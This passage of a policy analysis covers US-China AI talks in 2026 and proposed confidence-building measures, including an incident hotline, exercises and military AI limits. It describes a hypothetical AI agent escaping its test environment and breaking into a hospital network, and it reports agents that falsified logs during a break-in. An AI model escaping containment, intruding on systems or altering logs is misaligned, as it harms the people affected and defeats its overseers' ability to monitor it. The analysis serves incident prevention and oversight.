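Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in charge. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

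At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The incident channel does not seem to have been ready by then, since a report on the speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), describes the two countries as still establishing it.

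Sharing methods for testing models is an ambitious aim, and Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as one of the riskier subjects for joint work. The two governments could avoid much of the risk by comparing when they test and who must approve a release, without discussing how to get the best performance from a model.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He said that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). Such an understanding would go much further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

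The Chinese account was less specific. According to Rediff, the official news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the meeting.

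Even Bessent's version leaves open whether a commander could approve a whole operation at the start or would have to confirm each attack, a question raised on Centrum.cz. A person who approves hundreds of targets an hour is involved in the decisions but may have little control over them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

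Several reasons could explain why nobody wrote the understanding down. Xi may have agreed to a general principle that Bessent later described too precisely. The leaders may have agreed on the rule but left their armed forces to work out what it meant. Or one of them may have wanted to avoid a text that critics could use against him. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. A strict rule about human approval would hinder them and any other armed force with this aim.

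China is willing to sign some statements on military AI. World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理* reports that on 25 November the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military uses of AI. But supporting governance in general is much easier than promising that a person will approve every major attack, so the statement is weak evidence of whether China would sign Bessent's version.

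American and Chinese officers could have discussed such a rule at meetings that month. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two navies held their regular maritime safety talks in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Public accounts of these meetings cover ships, aircraft and avoiding miscalculation, but do not mention AI.

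The Shenzhen understanding did not slow the technological competition. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. TechRadar reports that the Commerce Department had also restricted Chinese access to such chips through data centres abroad. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid imposing new restrictions just before a round of dialogue.

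### The November round

It remains unclear whether the next round of the AI dialogue took place. The Commerce Ministry said in September that it would happen before the end of November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November and were discussing the agenda and attendees. No other report gives that date.

The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have replaced the dialogue planned for November. On 24 November, five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. In it, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. There is no confirmed result to compare with the aims that Bessent and the Chinese negotiators had described. A missed date would not prove bad faith, since officials may have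 needed longer to agree on an agenda, but it would leave the most important terms of the incident channel undefined.

### What public statements reveal about private beliefs

Officials and state media speak to several audiences. *China Daily* publishes in English, and its editorial appeared days before a summit at which China wanted concessions. It would probably have denounced an American plan to restrict Chinese companies whether or not China's leaders privately feared losing control of AI. Trump was also speaking to voters and companies at home when he refused to share an American lead.

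A statement is more informative if it is inconvenient for the people who make it. Chinese officials made it harder to dismiss American warnings as fearmongering when they named recursive self-improvement as a risk. The framework also gives guidance to China's own developers, who would have to act on it. The framework is therefore better evidence than the editorial that some Chinese officials take the danger seriously. It does not show that Xi does, or that he would give up any advantage to reduce the danger.

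Trump's words are similarly hard to interpret. At the APEC summit he called superintelligence "almost completely good" but also said "we have to watch it", according to VOA. He rejected any "globalist regulation", yet he accepted an incident channel with China. He may be more worried than he admits, or he may have seen the channel as a harmless concession to people who are worried.

Actions can be ambiguous too, because a company may want everyone to slow down together and still keep buying computing power for as long as its competitors do. Huxiu doubts that Anthropic wants AI to slow down, because the company promised in April to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud technology. Yet Huxiu describes OpenAI's position as a prisoner's dilemma in which no company dares to stop first.

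Historians could judge Soviet suspicions of the Baruch Plan partly because they later learned what Stalin had ordered in 1945. Nobody has comparable records for 2026. The public evidence shows that Amodei's terms would have favoured the United States, but not whether Xi would have accepted fairer terms or Trump would have offered them.

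## Confidence-building measures proposed for AI, and how they would work

The United States and China still have not published rules for the incident channel they announced in September 2026, but for several years researchers have been suggesting how such a channel might work. Most of their proposals are confidence-building measures (CBMs).

### What the proposals are for

In 2021 the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn called for confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) draws on their article to distinguish three dangers. An *accident* happens when an AI system malfunctions. In *inadvertent escalation*, leaders or operators use AI badly and make a crisis worse. *Unintentional conflict* can follow when uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave makes it hard for states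 to send each other clear signals.

In 2021, Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems, mainly at sea and in the air. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a paper on confidence-building measures for AI in 2022. The work by Shoker and colleagues came out of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants listed seven measures, including hotlines, incident reports and crisis exercises.

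The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes new proposals that two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published in September 2026. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

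These measures have three main purposes.

| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| **Stop an accident from looking like an attack** | Hotlines, incident reports, crisis exercises |
| **Show what a system is for** | Published model reports, approval rules, exchanges on testing, labels on AI-generated content |
| **Show intentions** | Promises to keep AI away from nuclear decisions and critical infrastructure |

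An accident can be hard to explain even to one's own side. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Shoker and colleagues, the commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian but said nothing because he trusted the *Vincennes*'s more advanced radar system over his own judgment.

### A break-in at a hospital

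Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for software flaws. The agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a hospital's network in Chengdu, freezing patient records and forcing surgeons to postpone operations. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

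The hospital would probably notice first, but it would see only an intruder using rented servers, perhaps in a third country. Kyle Chan of Brookings warns in *AI risks from non-state actors* that a criminal group could make an attack look as if it came from another country. The company could identify the agent from its own logs if the agent had not altered them. OpenAI's agents falsified logs when they broke into Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. A company would therefore need to keep its logs where its agents cannot change them.

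The company running an agent may not have built the model behind it. In October 2026 researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent said the activity came from tests of other developers' models, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). A reporting rule should therefore apply to whoever was running the agent.

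The company next has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no American federal law requires such reports, although some states do. The White House accord on superintelligence commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but not to informing regulators. In this example, the company could stop the agent without reporting the break-in, and the White House might first hear about it from Beijing.

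If the countries were reversed, the Chinese government would have more power to demand answers. But according to Delo, oversight is split among several agencies, some of which lack technical skills, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's logs. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories also fear that disclosing problems would damage their reputations.

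The usual model for an AI channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Sara Al-Sayed (2026) of the Union of Concerned Scientists sees a basic weakness in this model. The centres pass on information about the governments' own actions, but private companies have most of the facts about AI.

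Once the American government knows, it has to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give the hospital an earlier warning, but could also produce a flood of reports about trivial incidents. The governments could combine the two by sending a routine notice within a few days of any confirmed break-in, and an immediate warning if the agent had reached a hospital, power grid, bank or military network. Sisson says communication should quickly reach both leaders if the agent had affected nuclear command systems or something equally critical.

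### The call

Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff run the channel, either at existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. The main American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry is responsible for both AI and nuclear weapons. Baptista and Chen report that the United States has no equivalent office.

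Suppose both governments set up desks that are open day and night, like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The American desk sends a short message in an agreed format, which states:

- which hospital the agent entered, and when
- the internet addresses it used
- when the company stopped it, or how the hospital can block it
- whether the break-in was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation
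- when the next message will follow

The choice of explanations comes from Jiang's proposal for a military hotline. The choice matters because the American official may not yet know what happened, and a confident first message that turned out to be wrong would look like a lie. The message leaves out the AI model, the company's safeguards and how the agent escaped.

The hospital's engineers need to know which software flaw the agent exploited so that they can fix it, but by telling them, the United States would also give China a way to attack any other networks that have the same flaw. The American desk could avoid this by warning the software's maker, which could repair the flaw everywhere before anyone published it.

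Chinese engineers can check the times and addresses against the hospital's records. If the break-in stopped exactly when the company says it stopped the agent, they can be fairly sure that the caller has identified the right agent. They still can't be sure that the break-in was an accident, because an attacker could stop an agent too. Evidence that the agent had also broken into American clinics would suggest that it was. The first message could include a hash of the company's logs, the kind of digital fingerprint proposed for monitoring data centres. If the company later shared the logs, investigators could use the hash to tell whether anyone had altered them since the call.

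A calculation shows how much the call might reassure Beijing. Suppose that Chinese officials initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered the break-in, and that they expect Washington to call after 90 per cent of accidents but only 30 per cent of deliberate attacks.

| How often Washington calls after an accident | Suspicion after a call | Suspicion if no call comes |
|---|---|---|
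| 90 per cent, because companies must report | 13 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 50 per cent, because many companies stay silent | 20 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 30 per cent, the same as after an attack | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |

A duty to report at home therefore makes a call more reassuring, but it also makes silence more alarming, because a government whose officials are merely slow could look guilty. Mistaking delay for guilt could be disastrous. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 American nuclear policy review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some very serious non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

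### When the call is false or nobody answers

A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could use the channel to claim an accident and gain time, as Brezhnev used the hotline to mislead Carter about Afghanistan. The receiving side should therefore keep protecting its networks and investigating while it talks. If it discovered the lie, it would have little reason to believe later calls, including honest ones, which gives a government that expects real accidents a reason not to lie.

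An unanswered call is a more likely problem, and a better telephone line would not prevent it, since Chinese officials may wait for the party leadership to decide on a response. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, wrote in January 2026 that the wait may last days or longer.

The two governments could require the leadership's approval for fewer decisions. Each desk could automatically confirm receipt of a message without commenting on it. The American desk could also send the technical details to China's computer emergency response team, which could help the hospital without discussing blame. Shoker and colleagues suggest that a similar organization could handle AI incidents. Both governments could agree in advance that a delay of a day or two was not a sign of guilt, although a frightened leader might ignore that agreement.

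### How other measures compare

None of the measures below would slow AI development, so they mostly avoid the main fear in the Chinese response to Amodei's proposal, which was that a rival's lead would be locked in. They differ in how they affect the other three suspicions: that cooperation would expose secrets, strengthen a rival, or restrain only the side that complies.

| Measure | Suspicion it eases | Suspicion it feeds | What it reveals | Could a greedy state copy it cheaply? |
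|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | One-sided promise, once reports prove accurate | Exposed secrets; one-sided promise at first | A failure and some technical traces | Yes, until it has an embarrassing failure to report |
| **Tabletop exercises** | One-sided promise, slightly | Exposed secrets | How officials make decisions in a crisis | Yes |
| **Exchanges on testing methods** | One-sided promise, if they show that the other side really tests | Exposed secrets; stronger rival | What testers look for and how they find it | Yes, and it may learn something useful |
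| **Published model reports** | Exposed secrets, because the publisher chooses what to include | One-sided promise | Abilities, limits and test results | Yes, if outsiders can't check them |
| **Limits on AI in nuclear command** | Exposed secrets and stronger rival, if there are no inspections | One-sided promise | Very little | Yes, unless it has to give up a system it wants |
| **Unofficial expert talks** | Stronger rival, if they avoid technical methods | Exposed secrets | How specialists see the risks | Yes |

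In a *tabletop exercise*, participants talk through an imaginary crisis. American and Chinese teams could play the hospital case and discover, for instance, that the Americans expected an answer within an hour but the Chinese needed two days. Shoker and colleagues warn that even simulations are difficult to organize when trust is low. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao suggests joint or parallel exercises. In a parallel exercise, each government could play the same case at home and share only its conclusions, which would reveal less about its crisis procedures than a joint exercise would.

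Exchanges on testing methods carry the greatest risk of strengthening the rival. A narrower proposal from the 2023 workshop is to share collections of dangerous requests that AI models should refuse. American export rules restrict sharing some weapons information with foreigners, so the collections would have to use public material. They would also cover only known dangers.

Chan suggests that the two countries agree on common guidelines for what models should refuse to do. This would discourage what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which a terrorist uses models from whichever country restricts them less. Each government could check the other's public models by making requests they should refuse, without inspecting a laboratory. But a user who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing, so the guidelines would work better for models that companies keep on their own computers.

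A published model report, often called a system card, describes what a model is for, what it can't do and how it performed in safety tests. Readers don't need access to the model, but they have trouble checking the report. Shoker and colleagues point out that rivals may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. For military AI, a government could instead publish which abilities need special approval and who has to give it. These rules would reveal even less than a system card, and observers could compare them with how officials behaved after an accident.

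Governments could also label the AI-generated images and recordings they use in diplomacy. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. A label on real government material would not have stopped whoever made the video, and people can often remove such labels or add false ones.

Proposed limits on AI in nuclear command build on the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sisson wants to extend this principle so that only humans would have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes similar red lines and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, both governments could use the term to justify very different amounts of autonomy.

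Even a clear promise about the final decision would not stop AI from influencing it. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) warns that AI could distort the intelligence that leaders receive or steer them towards more aggressive options. A president might then personally order an attack because of a false warning from an AI system. The two governments could reduce this risk by promising that officers would confirm any AI warning with a separate source. Neither could easily check whether the other was keeping the promise, but keeping it would be in each government's own interest.

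Unofficial talks between experts, known as *Track II* dialogues, are easier to hold because nobody has to speak for a government. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, lists loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and terminology among the subjects of recent American–Chinese talks, and reports that many experts on both sides have similar concerns. It is hard to tell whether the talks influence policy. Jiang published his hotline proposal shortly before the governments agreed on their channel, but the 2023 workshop had already suggested hotlines, so the timing is weak evidence that his proposal influenced them.

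### Making an offer less threatening

Giving both sides the same duties is the simplest way to make an offer look fair, but those duties can affect each side differently. AFP notes that most of the worrying incidents so far have come from American laboratories. If the United States and China both had to report incidents, the United States might report far more at first. Beijing could conclude that American AI was out of control, while Washington could conclude that China was hiding its failures. Both countries' reporting desks could therefore send a message every month, even if only to say that they had nothing to report. A government that wanted to hide an incident would then have to lie rather than stay silent, and the staff would get used to using the line.

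A neutral host could collect incident reports from both countries, remove company names and look for common causes. Shoker and colleagues note that this would require money and enough reliable staff. They also suggest that UNIDIR could host an exercise in testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Both governments would have to trust the host not to leak. A host is less useful in an emergency because it adds another step, so it would probably work best for studying past incidents.

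Cooperating on narrow topics limits what each side can lose. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, recommends starting with specific misuses by criminals and terrorists, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and adding measures one at a time. He also wants cooperation to leave room for economic development, which addresses China's fear that safety rules will hold it back. But Kydd's model suggests that small, safe steps reveal little about motives.

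Xiao advises governments to manage AI risks separately from their competition over capabilities. This is difficult in practice. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures that week, yet the Chinese account of the meeting still promised greater cooperation on AI.

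That meeting suggests talks on the two subjects can proceed side by side, at least when both leaders want them to. A more lasting arrangement would have different officials run the incident channel and keep it open during trade disputes. The governments could also agree not to use an incident report to justify new sanctions or export controls. Otherwise, a Chinese company would have good reason to hide an accident that showed how capable its model was. The United States might find this rule hard to accept if a report revealed a serious military threat, but it could keep the right to act on information it obtained elsewhere.

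### Objections to confidence-building

Leaders who have a communication channel might take more risks with autonomous systems because they expect to be able to explain any accident, but the other side may not answer. Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. War on the Rocks gives the example of Russia, which announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a successor to the Helsinki rules.

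War on the Rocks replies that a departure from agreed behaviour can provide an early warning. This is true only if the departure comes early enough, but Russia's announcement came about a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Regular test messages would show before a crisis whether the AI channel worked. Military planners should still assume that it might fail, and shouldn't give an AI system more freedom because the channel exists.

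Both sides could also use an incident-reporting channel to gather intelligence. Repeated reports would show how capable a country's AI agents were and how quickly its companies noticed when something went wrong. A government could even stage a small break-in to study the response. Reporting an incident that crossed a border would reveal less than reporting a near miss inside a laboratory, because the victim would already have traces of the agent on its own machines, while a rival might never have discovered the near miss. The two governments could therefore begin by reporting only cross-border incidents.

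Critics can also object that governments may talk instead of setting limits. War on the Rocks acknowledges that negotiating CBMs can become an end in itself. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi agreed that some minimal safeguards would be good. Asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Al-Sayed argues that a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable.

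The usual reply is that no stronger agreement is available. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. If they are right, the channel is not displacing a treaty, but it could still reduce the pressure for domestic rules by giving leaders something to announce. A good test of this would be whether the governments pass laws requiring companies to report incidents, since each can do so without the other's consent and the channel will not work well without such laws.
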